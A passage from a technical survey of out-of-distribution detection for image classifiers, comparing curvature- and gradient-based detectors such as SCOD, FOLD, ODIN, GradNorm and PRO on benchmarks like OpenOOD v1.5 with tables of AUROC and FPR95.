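Leaving out the other directions can only raise the score, so the approximation errs towards flagging inputs. On a network that estimates how far a digit has been rotated, a larger $k$ generally improved detection, but with diminishing returns. For the DenseNet, memory limited $k$ to 12, or to 30 when Sharma and colleagues used only the last 15% of the layers. With so few directions, SCOD may remove only a small part of an image's total sensitivity.

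### Results and cost of SCOD

Three of the tests used regression networks, which predict numbers instead of classes. One network rated red wines, and its OOD inputs were white wines. Another estimated the rotation of the digit 2, and its OOD inputs were other digits or 2s at unseen angles. The third estimated an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from simulated camera images. It had been trained only on images from clear mornings, and the OOD images came from other times of day and cloudy weather.

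The other two tests in the table used classifiers. The first classified the digits 0 to 4, with the digits 5 to 9 and pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The second kept five outputs of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network and used TinyImageNet as the OOD data. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Wine | Rotation | Aircraft | Digits 0–4 | CIFAR-10 | Time per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
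| SCOD | 96.6 | 90.9 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 90.8 | 141 ms |
| SCOD, last layers | 96.3 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 93.2 | 57 ms |
| Local Ensembles (uses the Hessian) | 93.3 | 67.7 | 84.2 | 95.7 | 91.9 | 152 ms |
| Laplace with sampled weights | 94.5 | 77.9 | 99.4 | 95.7 | 92.0 | 840 ms |
| Five separately trained networks | 87.0 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 96.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Entropy of the prediction | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 95.8 | 92.2 | 11 ms |

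SCOD helped most in regression. Regression networks output only an estimate, which has no entropy to use as a score, so the baseline is a constant. They also have no softmax that can saturate, so an unfamiliar gradient direction always raises SCOD's score.

On CIFAR-10, full SCOD did worse than the entropy of the prediction and took 13 times as long. The last-layer version beat entropy by one point and took five times as long. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the early layers detect patterns common to most natural images, which would make their curvature less useful.

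Preparing SCOD was fairly quick. It processed 30,000 images in under 30 minutes for the aircraft network, which has 11 million weights. In another test on that network, SCOD's score separated images on which the network made large errors from those on which it made small ones very well.

*Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out of Distribution Detection* casts doubt on whether the curvature of the training data helps. The paper replaces that curvature with an identity matrix, which treats every direction alike, and reports significantly better detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It attributes the improvement to poor alignment between typical features and Fisher curvature. The same replacement in SCOD would leave only the first term, the total sensitivity. The paper also found that the standard Laplace approximation improves greatly if training penalises Fisher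 information or favours flat regions of the loss, so the curvature's usefulness may depend on how the network was trained.

### Layer-wise gradients in generative models

Generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to their training data, as Glow did with house numbers. A method from 2024 uses parameter gradients to detect such images. For a generative model, the gradient is $g=\nabla_\theta\log p(x)$, and the Fisher metric measures its size as

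$$g^{\top}F^{-1}g$$

where $F$ is the average of $gg^{\top}$ over samples from the model. Dividing by $F$ makes gradient components comparable, since some weights have large gradients for every image.

Inverting $F$ is infeasible for a large model, but the largest entries of $F$ tend to lie on its diagonal. The method therefore approximates the metric with the squared gradient norm of each layer. It estimates the joint distribution of these norms for familiar images and flags an image whose norms are improbable under that distribution.

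The standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, on which approximate mass failed, shows why a separate norm for each layer can help. Suppose the model has learned a mean for each dimension and one shared standard deviation, and we treat the means as one layer and the standard deviation as another.

| Quantity | Typical sample | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm for the means | about 55 | 0 |
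| Absolute gradient for the log standard deviation | usually below 160 | 3,072 |
| Full Fisher metric | about 3,073 | 1,536 |

The origin has the highest likelihood, and it also looks more familiar than a typical sample under the full Fisher metric. But each of the two separate norms is far outside its usual range.

Gradient norms also avoid likelihood's dependence on how the data are encoded. A reversible change to the brightness scale can multiply the likelihoods of different images by different factors. These factors don't depend on the model's weights, so they disappear from $\nabla_\theta\log p(x)$. The developers report that the method outperformed a typicality test, which flags unusually high or low likelihoods, for most combinations of models and image datasets.

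### Measuring the Hessian on unfamiliar images

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests directly whether the loss is more curved for unfamiliar images. The researchers estimated the Hessian of each dataset's average loss with respect to all the weights. The table gives each Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

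| Training data | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

Near-OOD images had larger eigenvalues than familiar ones on every benchmark. The far-OOD averages combine datasets with very different eigenvalues. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the eigenvalue was 4,766 for house numbers but only 845 for scenes, close to the 769 for near-OOD images from TinyImageNet. The trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions, was nearly the same for near-OOD images (25,447) and far-OOD images (26,034), compared with 10,578 for familiar images.

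These measurements use the Hessian, which is not the same as the Fisher matrix. For cross-entropy loss with target $y$,

$$H=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J+\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\nabla_\theta^2f_k$$

Sharma and colleagues argue that the second term is close to zero on well-fitted training data, which is reasonable because $p$ is then close to $y$. They also write that it vanishes for ReLU networks, but this is wrong when the Hessian covers several layers. For example, a two-layer network with output $w_2w_1x$ has a mixed derivative of $x$ with respect to its two weights. On an unfamiliar image, the target and the prediction may differ, so the second term could contribute to the measured curvature.

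The paper also proves that unfamiliar inputs have larger expected curvature in a simple model with two Gaussian classes. The proof rotates and rescales the class means to represent unfamiliar data, and requires that the new means lie no further from the decision boundary than the old ones. The theorem therefore covers unfamiliar inputs with lower average confidence, but not confident mistakes. For example, if the classes have means of −2 and 2 and the unfamiliar data have means of −4 and 4, the condition fails and the unfamiliar data have smaller curvature.

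### FOLD

Estimating the full Hessian for each image would be too slow for most uses. The paper's detector, FOLD, instead uses the curvature of the energy score with respect to the last-layer features. If $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$, the logits are $f_k=w_k^{\top}h+b_k$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_h^2\log\sum_k e^{f_k}=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

There is no second term here because the last layer is linear. Taking the trace gives

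$$s(x)=\sum_k p_k\lVert w_k\rVert_2^2-\Big\lVert\sum_k p_kw_k\Big\rVert_2^2=\sum_k p_k\lVert w_k-\bar w\rVert_2^2,\qquad \bar w=\sum_k p_kw_k$$

FOLD's score is the spread of the class weight vectors around their average, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. A high score indicates an unfamiliar image. FOLD computes the score from only the probabilities and the stored weights, so it needs no backward pass and takes about as long as ordinary classification.

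Suppose the weight vectors are (3, 0) for dog, (2, 1) for cat and (0, 3) for truck. FOLD gives an image a score of 0.5 if its predicted probability is split evenly between dog and cat, and 4.5 if it is split evenly between dog and truck. The softmax score is the same for both. FOLD therefore treats confusion between similar classes, which is common on familiar images, as weaker evidence that an input is out-of-distribution than confusion between dissimilar ones.

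If the weight vectors are all equally far apart, the spread is proportional to $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, so it depends only on the probabilities. This may explain why the logit Hessian and the feature Hessian both gave an AUROC of 92.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the feature Hessian was better, at 88.7% compared with 86.4% for the logit Hessian.

Large features can saturate the softmax and make the curvature vanish, so FOLD first shortens them:

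$$\tilde h=\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert_2^{\alpha}},\qquad 0<\alpha\le1$$

If the biases are ignored, this is the same as giving each image its own temperature, $\lVert h\rVert_2^{\alpha}$. The value of $\alpha$ was chosen from ten options using OOD validation images whose classes didn't appear in the test data. Full normalisation, $\alpha=1$, worked best on CIFAR-10, while $\alpha\approx0.2$ suited ImageNet.

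The table gives averages in percent over the OOD test sets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.35 | 48.73 |
| ODIN | 84.12 | 56.24 |
| Energy | 85.42 | 49.99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.23 | 43.24 |
| FOLD | 87.20 | 42.42 |
| AutoFOLD | 86.24 | 43.67 |

AutoFOLD chooses $\alpha$ without OOD images. It takes in-distribution validation images, removes the logit of the correct class to imitate an unknown object, and picks the $\alpha$ that best separates the original predictions from the altered ones. With $\alpha$ chosen this way, FOLD no longer had a higher AUROC than nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD dataset, the automatic choice lowered AUROC from 78.1% to 71.0%, compared with 78.5% for the softmax score.

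FOLD's score also doesn't increase from near-OOD to far-OOD inputs, although the full Hessian's largest eigenvalue does. On CIFAR-100, the average trace of the feature Hessian was 0.55 for familiar images, 1.39 for near-OOD and 1.26 for far-OOD. The paper nevertheless describes the trace as increasing steadily with distance from the training data.

### How much of the improvement comes from curvature

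An ablation in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies the same kinds of normalisation to other scores. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Data and score | No normalisation | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 89.83 | 91.92 | 92.01 |
| CIFAR-10, FOLD | 89.72 | 92.42 | 92.46 |
| ImageNet-200, softmax | 87.41 | 88.31 | 87.65 |
| ImageNet-200, energy | 87.51 | 87.38 | 64.92 |
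| ImageNet-200, FOLD | 87.81 | 88.65 | 62.23 |

Most of FOLD's advantage over the ordinary softmax score comes from normalisation. On ImageNet-200, partial normalisation alone raises the softmax score's AUROC by 0.90 points, and replacing the softmax score with curvature adds only 0.34. On CIFAR-10, FOLD without normalisation is slightly worse than the softmax score.

Full normalisation ruins FOLD on ImageNet-200 but barely affects the softmax score. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of useful information about feature magnitude. That can't be the whole explanation, because the softmax score loses the same information. Normalisation probably also hurts FOLD by shortening the features, which shrinks the logits and makes the probabilities nearly equal, as a high temperature does. The softmax score then still ranks images by how far the top logit is above the mean. FOLD's score is close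 to the spread of all the weight vectors, which is the same for every image. To first order, its differences between images depend on whether the higher logits belong to classes whose weight vectors are far from the average, which has little to do with confidence. The energy score fails in a similar way, because for small logits it ranks images mainly by their mean logit.

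## Benchmark results on near and far distribution shift

Most of the results so far come from the papers that introduced the detectors, and each paper used its own networks, OOD images and tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which removes most of these differences. Chen and colleagues tested PRO on the same benchmark, so we can compare it directly with ODIN and GradNorm.

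### The datasets in OpenOOD v1.5

The benchmark uses four ID datasets, each with its own near-OOD, far-OOD and validation images.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | The same four | The same 20 classes |
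| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | Other OpenImage-O images |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes ImageNet's classes. NINCO has only 5,879 images, selected by hand because some earlier OOD datasets were noisy. OpenImage-O is a selection from a large general photo collection.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same source collection, so they differ in their classes but hardly in style. The ImageNet groups reflect how hard each dataset was for detectors, but this doesn't determine which detector does best in each group.

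The near-OOD and far-OOD groups for ImageNet also changed between versions. In the first OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues counted only textures, handwritten digits and house numbers as far-OOD. The new version also puts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in that group, so near-OOD and far-OOD averages from the two versions aren't comparable.

### Faults in earlier tests

Zhang and colleagues criticise several papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, for tuning detectors on the same datasets used to test them. OpenOOD v1.5 uses the settings that give each detector the highest AUROC on separate validation images, whose classes don't appear in the OOD test data.

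This is fairer, but the validation images still come from the same collections as some of the test images. The CIFAR validation images resemble a near-OOD test set, while the ImageNet validation images resemble a far-OOD test set. Tuning may therefore favour near-OOD detection on CIFAR and far-OOD detection on ImageNet.

Another fault arises when methods train on example outliers that share classes with the test outliers. The network then only has to recognise classes it has already seen. Zhang and colleagues found this overlap in the first version of OpenOOD and removed it.

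Some OOD datasets also contained objects from the ID classes. Of TinyImageNet's 10,000 test images, Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes and 2,502 that overlapped with CIFAR-100 classes. Without this step, a detector that separated every truly unfamiliar image from the ID images, but couldn't distinguish the images wrongly labelled OOD from ID ones, would have had an AUROC of about 94% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100.

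Zhang and colleagues also excluded the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images from the original ODIN experiments, because resizing had left obvious artefacts that made detection trivial. ODIN had some of its largest gains on these datasets.

### ODIN on held-out classes

The original ODIN paper already reported that ODIN barely helped DenseNet detect near-OOD images, which came from 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes. The gains for two Wide ResNets were similarly small. The table compares FPR95, in percent, on this test and on shrunken LSUN scenes for the same networks.

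| Network | Held-out classes, softmax | Held-out classes, ODIN | Shrunken scenes, softmax | Shrunken scenes, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.1 | 81.1 | 84.9 | 45.9 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 80.4 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 49.0 |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | 82.4 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 51.2 |

Detection with the softmax score was about equally accurate for scenes and for images from held-out classes. ODIN greatly improved detection of the scenes but gained only two to four points on the held-out classes.

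Liang and colleagues relate this to the distance between datasets, which they measured by maximum mean discrepancy (zero when two distributions are identical). The discrepancy was 0.057 between the known and held-out classes, 0.120 for shrunken scenes and 0.43 for cropped ones, and ODIN generally did better at larger distances. Resizing artefacts, which the held-out classes lacked, may also explain part of ODIN's success on the shrunken scenes.

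Even the small gains on held-out classes came from settings tuned on images of those classes. As with DenseNet, the tuned settings for both Wide ResNets made the method's score close to the plain softmax score, with $T=1$ and pixel shifts of 0.0002 or less.

### Results on the common benchmark

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the datasets in each group. The CIFAR network is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50. The largest logit is a simple score that needs no gradient. "PRO" is the version that perturbs the image to lower the plain softmax score.

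| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 | 57.6 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 73.0 | 90.3 |
| PRO | 89.1 | 90.5 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 85.5 |
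| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

ODIN and GradNorm both did worse than the softmax score on near-OOD images for all three ID datasets. They also did worse on ImageNet-200, where the softmax score reached 83.3%, ODIN 80.3% and GradNorm 72.8%. PRO did better than the softmax score in all three near-OOD columns, but by about one point or less.

The nearest-neighbour detector, which measures distance to training features, had the table's best results on CIFAR-10, but it was five points below the softmax score on near-OOD images for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found no detector that was consistently best. They also found that near-OOD detection has improved more slowly than far-OOD detection, perhaps because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images.

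Averaging over all the OOD datasets can hide the difference between near-OOD and far-OOD results. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports average AUROCs on ImageNet of 83.6% for ODIN and 81.6% for the softmax score. ODIN has the higher average because three of the five datasets are far-OOD, but it does worse than the softmax score on the two near-OOD datasets.

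FPR95 is used here to mean the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. In the near-OOD test with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, it was 53.1% for the softmax score, 77.0% for ODIN, 38.2% for PRO and 37.6% for nearest neighbours. An operator who wanted to catch 95% of the OOD images would therefore have to reject more than a third of the ID images, even with the better detectors.

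### Why ODIN can make near-OOD detection worse

The largest-logit row helps separate the effects of ODIN's temperature and pixel shift. At a high temperature, ODIN without the shift ranks images much as the largest logit does. On near-OOD images, ODIN was 4.6 points below the largest logit for CIFAR-10 and between one and two points below it for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet's far-OOD images, ODIN beat the softmax score by four points, but the largest logit did just as well. The comparison is indirect because it ignores the mean logit and the exact temperature, but it suggests that the pixel shift caused most of the harm on near-OOD images and contributed little to the gain on ImageNet's far-OOD images.

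Chen and colleagues blame the harm on false confidence, which can also change the ranking at high temperature if the unfamiliar image has the steeper gradient. ODIN's score there is roughly $D+\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x D\rVert_1$, where $D$ is again the height of the top logit above the mean. Suppose a familiar dog has $D=4.0$ and a gradient norm of 300, while an unfamiliar apple that the network mistakes for a known object has $D=3.8$ and a norm of 500. A perturbation of $\varepsilon=0.0014$ raises the dog's score to 4.42 and the apple's to 4.50, so ODIN ranks the apple as more familiar.

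A near-OOD image might have such a steep gradient because it already contains some features of a known class, which a small change can strengthen. Random texture may have fewer such features. This would explain why the shift does more harm on near-OOD images, but Chen and colleagues offer their account only as an intuition and did not test it by comparing gradient norms.

Resemblance to the training data can't be the only cause. On the CIFAR-10 network, ODIN also lowered AUROC from 91.5% to 84.6% on house numbers and by three to four points on textures and scenes. It raised AUROC only on handwritten digits, from 92.6% to 95.2%. On a CIFAR-10 network that Chen and colleagues chose for its robustness to corrupted images, ODIN's AUROC on house numbers was 66.6%, compared with 90.9% for the softmax score. Hsu and colleagues had found a similar failure on house numbers with their own network.

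For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the original paper reported that ODIN raised AUROC slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%. On the benchmark's network, ODIN lowered AUROC from 87.2% to 82.2%. One difference is that Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on CIFAR-100 images, while Zhang and colleagues tuned it on TinyImageNet images.

That difference doesn't explain why ODIN also lost about five points on the TinyImageNet test images. Setting $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$ gives the softmax score, so a search that included those values should have avoided most of the loss. The benchmark's search therefore probably didn't include $\varepsilon=0$, which turns off the pixel shift. Including it could avoid much of the loss, but the chosen score would then often need no gradient.

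### GradNorm's failure on CIFAR-10

GradNorm's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was close to chance for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. This contradicts the original paper, in which Huang and colleagues reported the best average results on CIFAR-10 with a different network.

The likely cause is the feature norm, which GradNorm multiplies by a measure of confidence. Confidence alone did separate familiar from unfamiliar images, since the softmax score worked well on the same network. The feature norm must therefore have made the separation worse, for example because many unfamiliar images had larger features. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* supports this explanation, since rescaling all features to the same length improved the softmax score on CIFAR-10.

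Igoe and colleagues had found the reverse on their CIFAR-10 network, where multiplying by the feature norm greatly improved detection of house numbers. The training dataset therefore doesn't determine whether the feature norm helps. An operator would have to check each network, using some unfamiliar images or a convincing substitute.

GradNorm did better on the datasets with more classes. Its far-OOD AUROC was 57.6% with 10 classes, 69.1% with 100, 84.3% with 200 and 90.3% with 1,000. From 10 to 1,000 classes, its near-OOD AUROC rose from 54.9% to 73.0%, while that of the softmax score fell from 88.0% to 76.0%. Even with 1,000 classes, GradNorm beat the softmax score only on far-OOD images. The number of classes may not be the cause of these changes, because the ImageNet datasets also have larger images and the 1,000-class network is deeper.

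### Where PRO helps

PRO's clearest success on an ordinary network is in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Applied to the softmax score, it cut FPR95 by 15 points but raised AUROC by only one, from 87.2% to 88.2%. FPR95 depends on the unfamiliar images with the highest confidence, so lowering the scores of a few confidently misclassified images can greatly reduce it while barely changing AUROC.

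PRO did slightly better when Chen and colleagues applied it to generalised entropy, a score that measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. This version had an AUROC of 89.5% on CIFAR-100, close to the 89.7% for nearest neighbours, and it doesn't need to store training features. On handwritten digits, however, PRO lowered the softmax score's AUROC from 92.6% to 91.0%.

The gains were larger on the CIFAR-10 network that Chen and colleagues chose for its robustness. Averaged over the two near-OOD datasets, PRO with generalised entropy had an FPR95 of 25.8% and an AUROC of 93.2%, compared with 39.8% and 90.3% for the softmax score and 40.4% and 91.2% for nearest neighbours.

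This fits Chen and colleagues' hypothesis that robust networks help PRO, but three other robust CIFAR-10 models gave much weaker results. On two ensembles, which each combine several networks, PRO raised the softmax score's average FPR95 from 21.4% to 23.1% and from 25.2% to 29.1%. On a ResNeXt trained with AugMix, a method that blends training images with altered copies of themselves, FPR95 stayed at about 25%. AUROC changed by less than half a point on all three. The large gain may therefore depend on something specific to the first model, of which they had only one trained copy.

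On CIFAR-100, PRO's best near-OOD AUROC was 81.36%, compared with 81.31% for the generalised entropy it modifies, and FPR95 rose from 54.4% to 54.7%. The AUROC gain is too small to matter, because the softmax score's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.11 points across the benchmark's three training runs. On a robust ensemble trained on CIFAR-100, PRO improved generalised entropy by a modest 0.6 points.

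PRO's results on ImageNet were mixed. It raised near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 76.9% for the softmax score, but lowered it from 77.1% to 76.5% for the softmax score with a raised temperature and from 76.9% to 76.6% for generalised entropy. The raised-temperature version did gain two points of far-OOD AUROC, though. Chen and colleagues suspect that the versions with more settings depend more on the validation images. The raised-temperature version's trade-off fits this explanation, because those images come from the same collection as a far-OOD test set.

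Methods that reshape the network's activations did better on ImageNet. One of them, ASH, discards a large share of a late layer's activations and simplifies the rest. Its AUROC was 78.2% on near-OOD images and 95.7% on far-OOD images, higher than any score in the main table. On CIFAR-10 its scores were only 75.3% and 78.5%, well below the plain softmax score, so good results on ImageNet don't carry over to CIFAR either.

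### Training recipe and architecture

Changing how a network is trained can reverse the ranking of detectors, even when the architecture and test images stay the same. Chen and colleagues compared four ImageNet networks, one with ordinary training and three with different data augmentation methods. Among these methods, PixMix blends training images with other pictures, and RegMixup trains on both clean images and blends of two images. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent.

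| Score | Ordinary training | PixMix | AugMix | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0 / 85.2 | 76.9 / 85.6 | 77.5 / 86.7 | 77.0 / 86.3 |
| ODIN | 74.8 / 89.5 | 74.3 / 84.5 | 77.7 / 91.1 | 75.2 / 88.8 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 / 90.3 | 63.4 / 72.3 | 72.1 / 85.0 | 69.2 / 85.8 |
| PRO | 76.9 / 85.5 | 77.7 / 87.2 | 78.2 / 87.0 | 77.6 / 86.2 |

On far-OOD images, GradNorm beat the softmax score by five points with ordinary training but trailed it by 13 points with PixMix augmentation. Chen and colleagues conclude that weight gradients are highly sensitive to data augmentation. Since the softmax score hardly changed, the augmentation probably altered the feature norms.

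ODIN was more stable, and on the AugMix network it narrowly beat the softmax score on near-OOD images too. According to an appendix to the PRO paper, ODIN did worse than the softmax score on far-OOD images for all four networks, but the paper's results show a higher AUROC for ODIN on three of them.

Augmentation helped some other detectors considerably. When Zhang and colleagues combined AugMix with ASH, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in their comparison. The same training raised the softmax score's AUROC by only 1.5 points.

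Retraining the classifier to suit the detector has been less successful on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, Generalized ODIN reached an AUROC of 95.5% on the benchmark's far-OOD images, almost five points above the softmax score, but only 89.1% on near-OOD images. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 70.8% on near-OOD images, five points below the softmax score, and about the same as the softmax score on far-OOD images.

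Results also depend on architecture. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares detectors on four more convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

| Score | RegNet | DenseNet | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.1 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| Energy | 92.8 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
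| Nearest neighbours | 91.7 | 72.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

Nearest neighbours did almost four points better than the softmax score on RegNet and seven points worse on DenseNet. ASH was the best of these four scores on three networks and the worst on RegNet. The comparison doesn't include ODIN, GradNorm or PRO, but differences this large mean that a detector's result on one ResNet is a poor guide to how it will rank on another network.

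### Transformers, pretrained models and text

Zhang and colleagues also compared a ResNet-50 with two vision transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-T. The transformers classified ImageNet images more accurately (about 81% versus 76%) but were not clearly better at OOD detection. ASH and ReAct, which both change activations, did much worse on the transformers, while a modified Mahalanobis detector did better. This may be because researchers had designed most post hoc detectors for convolutional networks.

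GradNorm may do worse on transformers because of the feature normalisation described earlier. PRO has so far been tested only on convolutional networks, so its performance on transformers is unknown.

Large-scale pretraining improved detection with simple scores. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. They compared both with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size. CLIP, used without further training, detected far-OOD images much better than the classifier but gave mixed results on near-OOD ones. DINOv2 with a newly trained linear last layer did better than the classifier on both.

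These tests used only the softmax score and the largest logit, so they don't show how well ODIN, GradNorm or PRO work on such models. Like networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, CLIP may have learned about many of the supposedly unfamiliar objects in SSB-hard or NINCO.

The benchmark's main results cover only image classification. In a small additional test, Zhang and colleagues applied three scores to a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The softmax score's AUROC was 58.4% on textures and 39.7% on scenes, while the energy score's was 45.3% and 63.7%. Each of these two scores was worse than chance on one dataset, although both datasets contain images that look nothing like faces. The test didn't include gradient-based detectors.

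Neither OpenOOD v1.5 nor the PRO experiments include text. The earlier work on gradient norms in document retrieval and language models does, but neither task separates text that closely resembles the training data from text that clearly differs from it.

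## Whether sensitivity off the data manifold identifies unfamiliar inputs

The detectors in the preceding sections use different formulas, but most of them rely on the same argument, which has four premises:

1. Unfamiliar inputs lie off the data manifold.
2. A trained network's sensitivity there differs from its sensitivity on the manifold.
3. The difference has a stable sign, so the designer knows whether to flag high or low values.
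4. The difference is large enough to show in a single input.

A detector needs all four. For example, if the sign changes from one kind of unfamiliar input to another, the detector will rank some unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than the training data.

### New classes on the manifold, known classes off it

The idea that unfamiliar inputs lie off the manifold is most plausible for pairs of datasets such as CIFAR-10 and house numbers. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider it reasonable to assume that these two distributions don't overlap, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many draws. They add that this assumption is untestable.

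Sensitivity off the data manifold is much less likely to identify a fox photographed like the dogs in CIFAR-10. The photo lies among realistic images, and it may have every feature the classifier uses to recognise a dog. The classifier did not need to learn what separates dogs from foxes, because it was only trained to separate its ten classes. If feature collapse gives the fox the same last-layer features as a dog, every score computed from that layer is the same for both. The position paper *Position: supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* gives a more extreme case, in which a classifier of cats and dogs confidently misclassifies an airplane.

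If the manifold contains only what the training distribution can produce, it excludes foxes by definition, but it also excludes a dog that is blurrier than any training photograph. OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, formally defines a distribution as OOD if some region holds nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's. Heavily blurred dogs could satisfy this definition, yet the benchmark counts them as ID. The premise therefore either fails to cover the fox or also covers images that the detector should accept.

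### How scores respond to a change in look

*Full-spectrum detection* tests whether a detector can flag new classes while accepting known classes that look different. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added three kinds of images to the ID test set: images with corruptions such as blur, images of known classes in other styles, and images from a new round of collection. They kept the OOD images the same. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-50. SHE is a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

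| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

Most detectors in the benchmark lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. MOS, which trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

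The detectors do worse on the altered images than these averages suggest. The test set has 45,000 ordinary photographs and, going by the usual sizes of the three collections, about 50,000 altered ones. The AUROC for a mixed set is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, so we can calculate the AUROC for the altered images alone. Against near-OOD images, it is about 47% for the softmax score and 53% for GradNorm. The softmax score therefore ranks an image of a new class as more familiar than an altered image of a known class slightly more than half the time. Against far-OOD images, the figures are about 61% and 77%.

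GradNorm lost less than the softmax score, but this advantage depends on the training recipe. With AugMix augmentation, GradNorm's full-spectrum AUROC on near-OOD images rose to 67.1%, compared with 63.1% for softmax. With PixMix, GradNorm scored 61.1% and softmax 62.5%.

Zhang and colleagues object to flagging altered images because a person wouldn't call them unknown, and because a system that abstains on them gives up correct answers. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on ordinary photographs to 54.4% on the mixed set, which implies only about 35% on the altered images. Flagging a random altered image would therefore prevent an error more often than it would discard a correct answer, so a detector can be useful for predicting mistakes even if it is poor at identifying new classes.

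Some researchers want detectors to react to appearance. In *Natural Attribute-Based Shift Detection*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained three classifiers on data with one attribute held fixed, then tested them on data where that attribute differed. One classifier predicted gender from the faces of 26-year-olds and was tested on younger faces. Another judged whether book reviews from 2005 were positive and was tested on reviews from later years. The third predicted gender from X-rays of hands and was tested on brighter or darker images. The possible labels never changed, so all three tests involve only covariate shift. The table gives AUROC in percent, counting a flag on a shifted input as a success.

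| Shifted inputs | Softmax | ODIN | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, age 25 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| Faces, ages 15–16 | 69.4 | 60.1 | 68.7 | 59.9 |
| Faces, age 1 | 80.7 | 90.7 | 79.9 | 51.2 |
| Reviews from 2006 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
| Reviews from 2014 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| X-rays, 1.2 times as bright | 51.6 | 54.9 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| X-rays, twice as bright | 62.5 | 87.1 | 61.8 | 85.8 |
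| X-rays, 3.5 times as bright | 80.1 | 99.2 | 79.6 | 96.8 |

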